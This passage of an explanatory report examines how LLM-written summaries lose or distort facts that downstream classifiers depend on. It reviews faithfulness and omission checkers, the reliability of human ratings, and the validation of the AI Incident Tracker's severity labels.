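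The summaries often left out qualifications. For example, a company's revenue growth may look bullish until the reader learns that it came from a one-off sale. Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and found that caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but 9% in the summaries. Adding the lost context back restored the original label in 37% of the flipped cases, compared with 16–19% when the same number of other facts was added.

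Whether a summary flipped the label also depended on which model wrote it. When two models summarised the same document, the resulting labels differed about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries shifted companies' labels towards bearish, and others towards bullish.

The study had no human reference labels, so some flips may have corrected mistakes. Another of its results suggests that many did not. When a commercial forecasting product used simple summaries instead of the full documents, its forecasts correlated less strongly with later share returns. The published percentages imply a drop of about 13%.

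### Retraining on clinical summaries

In all these experiments, the classifier stayed the same while its input changed. For *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instead trained a new classifier on each kind of summary. They used 64,734 notes written when patients entered hospital, and three LLMs learned to predict from them whether the patient had heart failure, as about 22% did. The models learned from the full notes or from one of three kinds of summary:

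- a one-step summary, which an LLM wrote from the whole note
- a structured summary, made of four single sentences on the main complaint, medical history, examination, and family and social background
- a distilled summary, which condensed those four sentences again

The researchers evaluated the classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with heart failure than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC values below are averages over the three models.

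| Input | Average words | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | 0.769 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 | 0.742 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.921 | 0.732 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.900 | 0.718 |

Oss Boll and colleagues describe the distilled summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but a reduction from 412 words to 87 makes them only about 4.7 times smaller. The larger figure is close to the result of a different calculation in the paper, which divides the percentage cut in length (79.0) by the percentage loss in AUROC (4.0) to get 19.8.

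The losses are small for such a large cut. Phi-4 accounts for much of the drop with distilled summaries, falling from 0.941 to 0.873, while DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 0.935 to 0.917. Heart failure probably leaves many traces in a note, such as breathlessness, swollen legs and earlier heart disease, so a summary can omit some of them and keep enough for a diagnosis. But if a summary omits the death in the Port Ellery report, nothing else in the report indicates it.

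F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.718, proportionally more than AUROC. F1 is the more relevant figure for a pipeline that publishes labels, because it depends on the yes-or-no labels a classifier assigns at a chosen cut-off score, while AUROC depends only on how well the classifier ranks patients. The test set contained about 2,127 patients with heart failure, so if the classifiers missed as many cases as they wrongly flagged, the fall in F1 would mean about 110 more missed patients.

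The distilled summaries led to the worst predictions, even though an LLM judge gave them the best average score for avoiding fabrication (3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the one-step summaries and 3.70 for the structured ones). A summary with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong but also contains less evidence. The instructions may have removed some of that evidence, since the prompt for medical history asked for current medication only if it had recently changed, and a drug that a patient has taken for years can be a strong clue to heart failure.

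Unlike the studies of unchanged classifiers, retraining shows only how much useful information remains in the summaries, because the new classifier can learn to rely on whatever clues survive and adjust to the summariser's habits. If summaries rarely mention swollen legs, the retrained model learns to give little weight to the omission, while a model trained on full notes may treat it as a sign of good health. The researchers also chose a new cut-off score for each kind of input. Someone who puts a summariser in front of an existing classifier gets none of these adjustments, so the small losses in this study are closer to a best case.

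### Summarising long essays instead of truncating them

Some classifiers can't read a long text in full, so it must be summarized or truncated. Hua, Jiao and Wang (2025), in *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring*, tested summarization on 17,307 student essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Their scoring models accepted at most 512 tokens, so they used GPT-5 to shorten the longer essays, instructing it to preserve the writer's tone and not to improve the argument. They then trained the scoring models on the resulting texts.

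One of these models, RoBERTa, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.839 with the raters on 1,731 test essays, up from 0.76 in an earlier study that used truncated essays. BERT, a similar model, improved less, from 0.76 to 0.793.

This is what the error model predicts if truncation damages the evidence more often than summarising does. The quality of an essay depends on how the argument develops and ends, so losing the end matters more than it did for the policy topics that Sebők and colleagues studied. But Hua and colleagues took the truncation scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning that method, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. Most of the essays also needed no shortening, and neither method was compared with a model that could process the whole essay.

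The paper's headline result is 0.888 for a combined system, against 0.822 for the best earlier one. This result is less useful for this comparison because the combined system also used measurements from the original essays, such as length and spelling errors, and extra training essays from outside the dataset. GPT-5 is likely to correct misspelt words as it summarises an essay, which would remove part of the evidence for the score.

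The researchers also trained classifiers on one summariser's output and tested them on another's. The table shows weighted kappa for a classifier that combined four language models.

| Training summaries | Tested on GPT-5 | Tested on GPT-5 mini | Tested on GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.863 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.831 | 0.845 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.828 |

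Each classifier did best on the kind of summary it was trained on. The one trained on GPT-5 mini's summaries did worse when given GPT-5's, even though the highest score in the table came from GPT-5's summaries. The drop was therefore probably caused by the mismatch between training and use rather than by poorer information in the summaries. A team that upgrades its summariser without retraining its classifier could get worse labels.

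### Unconfirmed diagnoses in medical records

A source text can contain an error before it is summarised, and hospital records now include notes that AI tools helped to write. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied what happens when such a note raises a diagnosis without good reason. They had an LLM reword one passage in each of 300 hospital admission records. They then made a second version of the passage that also mentioned a new diagnosis as a possibility, for example as "suspected" or "not excluded". Another LLM summarised the hospital stay from each version of the record. They counted how often the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the second version.

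The main summariser, Gemma 4 26B, carried the inserted diagnosis forward in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. Rates for five other summarisers ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two summarisers rated most accurate on the unaltered records carried the diagnoses forward most often, possibly because a model that reproduces more of a record also reproduces more of its errors.

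The wording of the inserted text may matter too. When a different LLM wrote the insertions, the rates for the main summariser fell to 10.2% and 8.3%. That LLM added about five or six words per passage, compared with 16 for the first. Insertions of similar length reappeared at similar rates.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which record had the insertion. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be overcalls, meaning open possibilities that the record did not support. Seven of the 14 had reappeared in the summary, and five of those seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs with and without a reappearance, so seven out of 14 does not estimate how often overcalls reappear.

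General quality scores did not reveal the problem. For the main summariser, summaries with and without the inserted diagnosis did not differ significantly in their similarity to the doctors' own summaries or in an LLM's ratings of their accuracy and coverage. Comparing the summaries with the altered record would not expose the error either, because the record mentions the diagnosis.

This experiment produced only summaries, so Liu and colleagues did not measure how often a label would be wrong. That would depend on the classification rule. When the summaries mentioned the inserted diagnosis, they almost always presented it as a possibility, and they stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. A rule that counts only confirmed diagnoses would ignore nearly all of these mentions. A rule that counts any mention would mislabel up to a quarter of the altered records when applied to the main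 summariser's output. It would do worse on the full records, because every altered record contains the inserted diagnosis.

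## Checking summaries against their sources

A checker can find hallucinations by taking each statement in the summary and looking for support in the source. Finding omissions requires starting from the facts in the source and checking whether the summary includes them. Most automatic checks start only from the summary, so a summary can pass even if it leaves out the fact that determines the content's label.

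Older metrics did neither. ROUGE, the measure from the test on films and books, compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites an early large study in which over 30% of summaries contained hallucinations and ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness. An example in *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) shows why shared wording is a poor guide. A model summarizing an article about the death of the world's oldest person wrote a sentence using only words from the article, but it gave her date of birth, 5 March 1898, as the date she died.

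### Entailment, questions and LLM judges

A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text would also accept the statement. An entailment model estimates whether the source entails each sentence of the summary, and the summary's score is the share of sentences that pass. *PrefixNLI* (2025) scores summaries this way with MiniCheck, a model built for this kind of check.

In a summary of the Port Ellery report, "All four people went to hospital" would pass. "Police are investigating the operator" would fail because the report does not mention the police, and "The man of 71 is recovering" would fail because the report contradicts it.

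A question-answering check turns the summary's statements into questions. In FEQA, the software hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and a model writes a question that the hidden phrase answers. Another model answers the question from the source, and the software compares that answer with the hidden phrase. If a summary of the Port Ellery report states that "the bus driver misread a temporary road sign", one question would be "Who misread a temporary road sign?" The answer found in the report is "the bus", which doesn't match "the bus driver", so the sentence fails.

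When questions are written from the summary, none will cover a death that the summary omits. Writing the questions from the source and answering them from the summary can reveal the omission.

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and a written definition of an error. It returns a verdict or a rating, often with an explanation. Its answers can vary, so researchers often ask several times and combine the results. Builders can adapt a judge to their task, for example by telling it to ignore a wrong age but flag any change in the number of deaths. Judges can be expensive. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,200 checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with the paper's own small model, also called FaithLens.

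### Claim precision and fact coverage

One sentence can combine true and false statements, so many checks first split the summary into claims that each state a single fact. The usual score is:

claim precision = claims the source supports / all claims in the summary

Nothing in this formula depends on what the summary leaves out. A matching formula for omissions needs a list of facts that the summary ought to contain:

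fact coverage = required facts the summary states / all required facts in the source

Suppose the required facts for physical harm at Port Ellery are the four people's broken bones and the one death. Here are two possible summaries:

- **Summary A:** A driverless bus hit four people at a stop on Tuesday. All four went to hospital with broken bones. The operator said the bus had misread a road sign.
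- **Summary B:** A driverless bus hit four people at a stop and broke their bones. One of them, a man of 61, died.

Summary A makes four claims: the collision, the day, the injuries and the operator's explanation. Summary B also makes four: the collision, the injuries, the death and the dead man's age, which should be 71.

| Summary | Claim precision | Fact coverage | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
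| A | 4/4 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | 2 (wrong) |
| B | 3/4 = 75% | 2/2 = 100% | 3 (right) |

A builder who chose between them by precision would pick the summary that produces the wrong label.

Precision also favours short summaries. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that faithfulness scores fell as summaries grew longer, and that very short summaries scored well but could lack useful information. It therefore averages faithfulness with completeness, but this average can still be high when a summary omits a decisive fact. For example, a summary that makes no false claims and omits only the death from ten required facts averages 95%.

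The hard part of measuring coverage is listing the facts a summary should include. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) takes these facts from a set of documents that it assumes contains everything important, then uses entailment or questions to test whether an answer includes them. But the documents may also contain irrelevant details, and a good summary would lose points for omitting those.

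### How well current checkers perform

Si and colleagues tested checkers on 12 datasets of claims and their sources. The table gives macro F1 scores, out of 100, for the average and for two kinds of summary.

| Checker | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Meeting summaries | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (2023) | 45.7 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 70.0 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
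| GPT-4o as judge | 62.3 | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 87.9 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 87.2 | 86.4 |

AlignScore and MiniCheck replaced earlier entailment models, which were poor at detecting the variety of errors in summaries. Both now score below the best LLM judges, but FaithLens, a small model built on Llama 3.1 8B, is competitive with those judges. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 56.3 before it was trained for this task. Splitting claims into smaller ones made little difference, moving AlignScore's average from 75.6 to 76.1 and GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 85.9.

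Performance varies by material, so a good average doesn't guarantee good results in a particular pipeline. The test data can also be wrong. Si and colleagues used cleaned datasets because an earlier review had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled.

Summaries of specialist texts can be harder to check. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared entailment scores with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best score correlated at only 0.30 with the human faithfulness ratings. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which an entailment check should find.

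*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested its FaithJudge method on summaries of articles on which other detectors had often disagreed. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a checker catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. FaithJudge scored 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini-high as judge, 79.5% with GPT-4o and 60.8% with Llama 3.1 8B.

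A checker with 84% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination, and the checker is equally accurate on faulty and sound summaries. It catches 84 of the faulty ones but also flags 144 sound ones. This example is pessimistic, because ordinary articles should be easier to check than the disputed ones on which the 84% was measured.

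### Results by type of error

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations, and human annotators marked ten types of error. Under the study's strict rules, 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, and 29.7% failed to mention at least one turn (one speaker's contribution). The judges then looked for one type of error at a time. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

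| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a turn | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Puts turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Presents a speaker's statement as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Adds an outside explanation | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Names the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Links the wrong details | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Adds something nobody said | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Changes the meaning of a phrase | 55.0% | 51.6% |

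Both judges performed close to chance at detecting changed meanings, which include exaggerations and questions rewritten as statements. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models flag such changes less readily than the annotators did, so some of the disagreement may come from different standards. A severity rule may need the annotators' stricter standard, because "may have died" and "died" can lead to different scores.

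The judges' best result for detecting any hallucination was 68.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that listed detailed error types. GPT-5 did much better at detecting missing turns. In that test, the model was prompted to check each turn in order, so it did not have to work out what might be missing.

Some checks detect wrong names more easily than errors in how facts connect. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) tested a low-compute detector that uses word statistics. It weakly detected names from outside the article (AUROC 0.646) and swapped names (0.562), but showed no significant signal for unclear references or wrong links between statements.

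LLM judges also penalise some errors more than others. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted errors into news summaries and had two small judge models rate them from 1 to 5. One model, Themis, typically gave a 2 to summaries with swapped names or reversed meanings and a 3 to those with wrong numbers or dates. The test kept only cases in which the error changed the rating, so it doesn't show how often the judges missed an error. A severity label may depend on the number of deaths but not on a victim's name, so a general quality rating can penalise a wrong name more than a wrong death count, even when the death count matters more for the label.

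### Finding omissions

Omissions can greatly outnumber hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

An omission check has to decide whether a source sentence matters and whether the summary covers it. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score every source sentence on both questions and score how well the source supported each summary sentence. They then set cut-off scores to limit the errors that would escape review. The summaries came from five collections of medical texts.

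| Error | Share of errors caught | Share of text flagged for review |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 83–95% | 8–24% of summary sentences |
| Omissions | 89–92% | 26–72% of source sentences |

For one collection of hospital records, averaging 359 sentences each, a reviewer would have to read about 236 flagged source sentences per record, or about two-thirds of the source. Much of this burden comes from the broad standard for what counts as an important omission. GPT-5 set the reference labels, using human-written summaries as a guide, and counted 61% of the sentences in those records as omissions. Any short summary would fail that standard because it has to leave out most of the source.

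People also overlook omissions. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians who compared summaries with their sources noticed 50.4% of the omissions without help. When they used software that flagged omissions, either the software flagged or the clinician noticed 79.0%, and reviews took no longer.

To identify important omissions, Lin and colleagues trained a model on clinician-written hospital summaries to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include. An LLM then checked whether an AI-written summary covered the highest-ranked sentences. In a test on 25 hospital stays, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 56% of the omissions this method flagged, compared with 33% when an LLM judged importance instead. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% of the omissions flagged by the trained model's method and 7% of those flagged using the LLM's judgment, so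 what counts as an important omission is partly a matter of opinion. The test didn't measure how many omissions the method missed.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested a different method, which checks whether a summary includes one chosen fact. The software changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and leaves the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source. The probability should fall after the change if the summary states the original figure, and should hardly move if the summary omits it.

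On 80 pairs of summaries, with and without a chosen fact, this method had an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. The best text-only check scored 0.640, and repeated polling of an LLM scored 0.552. But a simpler version of the method fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after an adjustment for how the model responded to harmless rewording, so much of its signal came from wording rather than meaning. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the low scores for the text-only checks are weak evidence of how well a leading LLM would answer a direct question such as "Does this summary mention a death?"

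### How reliable human ratings are

Researchers judge automatic checkers against human ratings, which have errors of their own. How much raters disagree can depend on the rating method. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of whole summaries with scores averaged from ratings of separate clauses. For summaries of science fiction stories, the typical spread between raters was 18.5 points out of 100 when they rated whole summaries and 6.8 when they rated clauses.

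Rating a random half of the clauses put the summaries in nearly the same order as rating all of them (Kendall's tau of 0.89). This saves time when comparing summarisers, but a rater who reads half the clauses has only a 50% chance of seeing a clause that misstates a death toll.

Agreement between raters does not prove that they found all the errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) studied 96 summaries of short amateur stories. Workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk rated 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers from Upwork rated 64% faithful, and the researchers rated 45% faithful.

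The researchers then hired three Upwork annotators to check every sentence. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and found 35 unfaithful summaries. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, found 19 that the annotators had missed, but missed 11 that the annotators had found. In a third method, GPT-4 suggested possible errors for other people to check. This uncovered more real errors but also led people to accept some that weren't real. The researchers reviewed and combined the results and counted 60 unfaithful summaries, of which the Upwork annotators had found fewer than six in ten. Stories leave more to interpretation than most news reports, so annotators may miss a smaller share of unfaithful news summaries.

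A rating of a whole summary may also hide a false sentence. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human raters apply this rule. They had five LLMs label each sentence in four existing datasets, then compared the labels with human ratings of whole summaries. In two datasets, with all five LLMs, the human ratings correlated better with the average of the sentence labels than with the ratings the strict rule would give. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

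Errors by the LLMs could produce a similar pattern, because one false alarm makes a whole summary fail the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample by hand. The most accurate LLM got 10–14% of sentences wrong, and the least accurate got up to 29% wrong. Their calculations suggest that these error rates are too low to explain the result.

They also reread 78 sentences that all five LLMs had flagged in summaries that people had rated faithful. Of these, 61 were unfaithful, with the share ranging from 50% to 89% across the datasets. These were the most suspicious cases, so the figure does not mean that most summaries rated faithful contain an error. In the four datasets, between 2% and 40% of the summaries rated faithful had a sentence that all five LLMs flagged.

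Lenient human ratings also affect the rankings of automatic checkers. If raters give a high score to an otherwise good summary with one false sentence, a checker that does the same will agree with them more often than a stricter one. That sentence may be the only one that matters for assigning a label, so people building classification pipelines need ratings of individual sentences or claims.

### Checking the evidence for a label

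A faithfulness score usually gives every claim equal weight, but a label may depend on only one of them. This helps explain why the DistillNote summaries with the best score for avoiding fabrication led to the worst predictions, and why general quality scores did not reveal the diagnoses inserted into hospital records. Even a perfectly faithful summary can change the tone that a slant label depends on, or repeat an error in the source.

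A check restricted to label-relevant evidence would start from the labelling criteria. For physical harm, the builder might write two questions: how badly were people hurt, and did anyone die? A model would answer both from the source, quoting the passage it used, and then separately from the summary. The software would flag any difference. For the Port Ellery report and Summary A, the results would be:

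| Question | Answer from the report | Answer from Summary A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly were people hurt? | Broken bones | Broken bones | Match |
| Did anyone die? | Yes, one person | Not stated | Flag |

As with sparse reports, "not stated" has to be a separate answer from "no". Summary B would pass despite its wrong age.

This is an omission check in which the labelling criteria, instead of a general sense of importance, determine what the summary must contain. It therefore avoids the problem that made most of a hospital record count as an omission. The check also requires deciding whether a summary covers a given fact, which strong models can do well. On a set of doctor–patient conversations, GPT-5 agreed with two clinicians about coverage as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other, with an F1 score of 0.91 in both cases. But neither Bedi and colleagues nor Lin and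 colleagues assigned labels from their summaries, so their results don't measure how many wrong labels such a check would prevent.

The check requires reading the source again, so summarising saves less work. It cannot find a death that the retrieved article does not mention, and a model that misreads a passage may give the same wrong answer from both the source and the summary. The check works better for severity and cause than for slant or sentiment, because a writer may convey attitude through dozens of word choices that a short list of questions would not cover.

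## Checking the labels against human judgement

A summary can pass every check against its source and still get the wrong label, because the classifier can make errors too. To measure how often the whole pipeline is wrong, people have to read and label the source texts themselves.

### How to run the comparison

Researchers draw a sample of source texts, and at least two reviewers label each one from the full text, using the same written criteria as the pipeline. The reviewers work separately and don't see the pipeline's summaries or labels, which could influence them. The researchers first calculate how often the reviewers agree. The reviewers then discuss the texts they labelled differently and settle on a reference label for each, and the researchers compare the reference labels with the pipeline's.

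How often two careful readers agree before the discussion shows how clearly the criteria define the label. If they often disagree, the reference labels depend partly on which reader persuaded the other.

The sample needs to be fairly large. If a pipeline is right 80% of the time, a margin of error of four percentage points either way requires about 400 texts. Rare labels require more. If 5% of reports describe a death, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten such reports.

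One solution is to sample by the label the pipeline assigned. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a study of brain scans, used an LLM to screen 210,761 clinical summaries for signs of brain disease or cognitive impairment. The LLM marked 192,829 as negative after a first question and sorted the rest using three further questions. A reviewer then read 25 summaries rejected at the first step, 25 rejected at the second and 50 that the LLM had marked positive. The LLM had marked positive 43 of the 45 summaries that the reviewer considered positive, a sensitivity of 96%.

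That figure applies only to the audit sample, in which half the summaries were positive by design. Both missed cases were among the 25 summaries rejected at the first step. If those 25 were a random draw, the LLM missed about 8% of 192,829 summaries, or about 15,400. It marked at most about 8,400 as positive, of which 86% were correct in the audit. Its sensitivity across the whole collection would then be about 32%, but two misses in 25 is very weak evidence, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 79%. Anyone who samples by label has to weight the results back to the full collection and needs a large sample from the biggest group.

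Overall accuracy can also be misleadingly high. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, an LLM marked which of 404 signs and symptoms appeared in each of 303 hospital admission notes. It matched a physician on 99.3% of the labels, mainly because most patients have very few of the 404. The LLM found 69.7% of the signs and symptoms the physician had marked as present.

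### The AI Incident Tracker's spot-checks

The first evidence about the AI Incident Tracker's accuracy came from informal spot-checks. In April 2025, Mylius reported that these suggested about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He did not say how many incidents were checked. Disagreements were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for those with numerical criteria. A few ratings differed by much more, and he traced some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports.

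The 20% is a share of incidents, and each incident had ratings for ten kinds of harm. If one rating being off was enough for an incident to count, an error rate of about 2% per rating could produce the 20%, just as a low error rate per sentence adds up over a whole summary. An error of two points is also much more serious on the present 1–5 scale than on the 0–10 scale used at the time.

### The pilot of June 2026

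The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a more formal test in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports of ten incidents and classified them under five taxonomies. The sample had one incident from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers then agreed on reference labels, and the team compared eight LLMs' labels with these.

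| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Results with the original prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models matched or beat the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four models did worse than chance |
| Cause | 30 | All models beat the baseline |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most models were close to the baseline |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Some models fell short by about one incident |

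The human baseline is the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. It was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level, which has four categories from minimal to unacceptable. Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.2 all had negative kappas for the risk level. Across all the models and prompts tested, 43% of the wrong ratings were too high and 57% were too low.

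The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their risk ratings, especially where they disagreed with the reviewers, and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Haiku was one of the three models that beat the severity baseline most clearly, but because its ratings varied so much between runs, part of its good score may be due to chance.

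The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that LLM classification has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". Ten incidents are too few to establish that. For three of the taxonomies, one incident changes the exact-match score by ten percentage points, and a model that matches the reviewers on eight of ten could have a true match rate from about 44% to 97%. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from the same ten incidents, so a single confusing report can affect ten ratings. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) also had two people check ten items. Both people matched the model's labels every time, but Venkat and Anjali judged ten items too few even to calculate kappa.

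Revising the prompt on the same ten incidents further inflates the final result. Suppose six prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%. If their results were independent, the best of the six would score at least eight out of ten about two-thirds of the time. The real effect is smaller because similar prompts tested on the same incidents give related results. The clarifications were also written to fix disagreements on these incidents, so they might not help with others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this and plans to test the prompts on incidents it has set aside.

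The human baseline is also easy to beat. The reviewers' agreement of 0.31 on severity is weak, and the pilot compares it with a different measure, the model's agreement with the consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten labels, and each gives way on two of the other four. Each has then matched the consensus on eight labels. A model that matches it on seven beats the baseline of six, although it did worse than either reviewer. The reviewers' score of eight is inflated, since they wrote the consensus themselves. The sepsis study avoided the problem by measuring both the LLM and a human against the same physician. The LLM had a kappa of 0.69 with that physician, and a second physician had a kappa of 0.73.

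Some categories are too rare for a pilot of this size to cover reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page reports that 4% of incidents in 2025 were at the "unacceptable" risk level. At that rate, a random sample of ten incidents would include none at that level about two-thirds of the time.

The tracker's pages differ on how far validation has gone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, says that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed". On the incident timeline page, the Initiative describes the labels' agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts and promises an article. The severity scale on that page now covers 13 kinds of harm, but the pilot tested ten.

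### Deciding whether a model can replace a reviewer

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a fairer way to compare a model with human reviewers. Researchers leave out one reviewer at a time and check, for each text, whether the model or the omitted reviewer agrees better with the remaining reviewers. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the reviewers, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 texts.

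*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the often impractical requirement that all reviewers label the same texts. Its software repeatedly draws a sample of texts with three human labels each, then replaces one label per text with the model's. The model passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than about 10%, allowing for chance. Around 100 texts are often enough.

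Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the best prompt for each case, the models passed the test in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Whether a model passed depended most on the task. With the standard prompt, every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

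This test is weaker when human agreement is low. Its allowance is a share of human disagreement, so it grows from 0.01 when human agreement is 0.9 to 0.07 when agreement is 0.3. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and they stress that a pass doesn't prove the labels carry a useful signal. The tracker's 0.31 for severity would probably be high enough, though it comes from a different measure of agreement. But the pilot had only two reviewers, too few for either test.

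### Validating each step separately

The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) tested the two steps of a similar pipeline in separate studies. An LLM tool called the AI Reader extracted 81,758 short summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits. For each of nine variables, such as a policy's effectiveness, a small classifier then sorted the summaries into categories such as "effective" and "partially effective".

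Dzebo and Kappe (2026), in *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, tested the classifiers on summaries that people had labelled. The test summaries came from documents that the training had not used, which is good practice. The reported results are inconsistent, however:

| Result | Accuracy in the text | Accuracy in the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine variables | 90% | 84.8% (calculated from the table) |
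| Effectiveness | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| Agenda-setting | 100% | 79.7% |
| Content coherence | 100% | 89.2% |

The table is the safer source because it gives the size of each test and a margin of error. Each test had between 67 and 102 summaries, so the figures are still uncertain by roughly six to eleven percentage points either way.

The people who labelled the test data worked from the summaries, so the accuracy figures cover only the second step. If the AI Reader left out a policy's main failure, the person and the classifier could both label the summary "effective", and this would count as a success. The first step may miss a lot. When the team improved how it converted the documents to text, the average number of summaries per document rose from 21 to 35.

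There is much less evidence for the first step. Kappe and Dzebo (2025), in *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?*, compared the AI Reader with their own reading of four documents and put its accuracy at about 85%. They ran the tool about ten times on each document and refined the prompts between runs, so the 85% figure has the same problem as the tracker's revised prompt. Consistency between runs ranged from 69% to 90%, depending on the document. They saw no invented facts, possibly because the prompts required page references and direct quotations, but the tool sometimes missed relevant information.

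Neither study measures the accuracy of the final labels. If each step were right 85% of the time, with independent errors that never cancelled out, about 72% of labels would be right. This is only a rough estimate, because the two percentages measure different things. To measure combined accuracy directly, analysts would have to read some of the documents and assign categories without seeing the summaries.

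### Labelling the full text and the summary

The tracker's pilot, by contrast, compares final labels with labels from the full reports, so it covers every step but can't show which step caused an error. If a model gave the Port Ellery crash a 2 for physical harm, the summary might have omitted the death, or the model might have misapplied the scale.

The researchers can separate these causes by running the classifier again on the full text of each report, with the same model and labelling instructions, and comparing both sets of labels with the reference labels. This takes no extra work from the reviewers.

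Here are invented results for 200 reports:

| | Summary: right label | Summary: wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text: right label | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| Full text: wrong label | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

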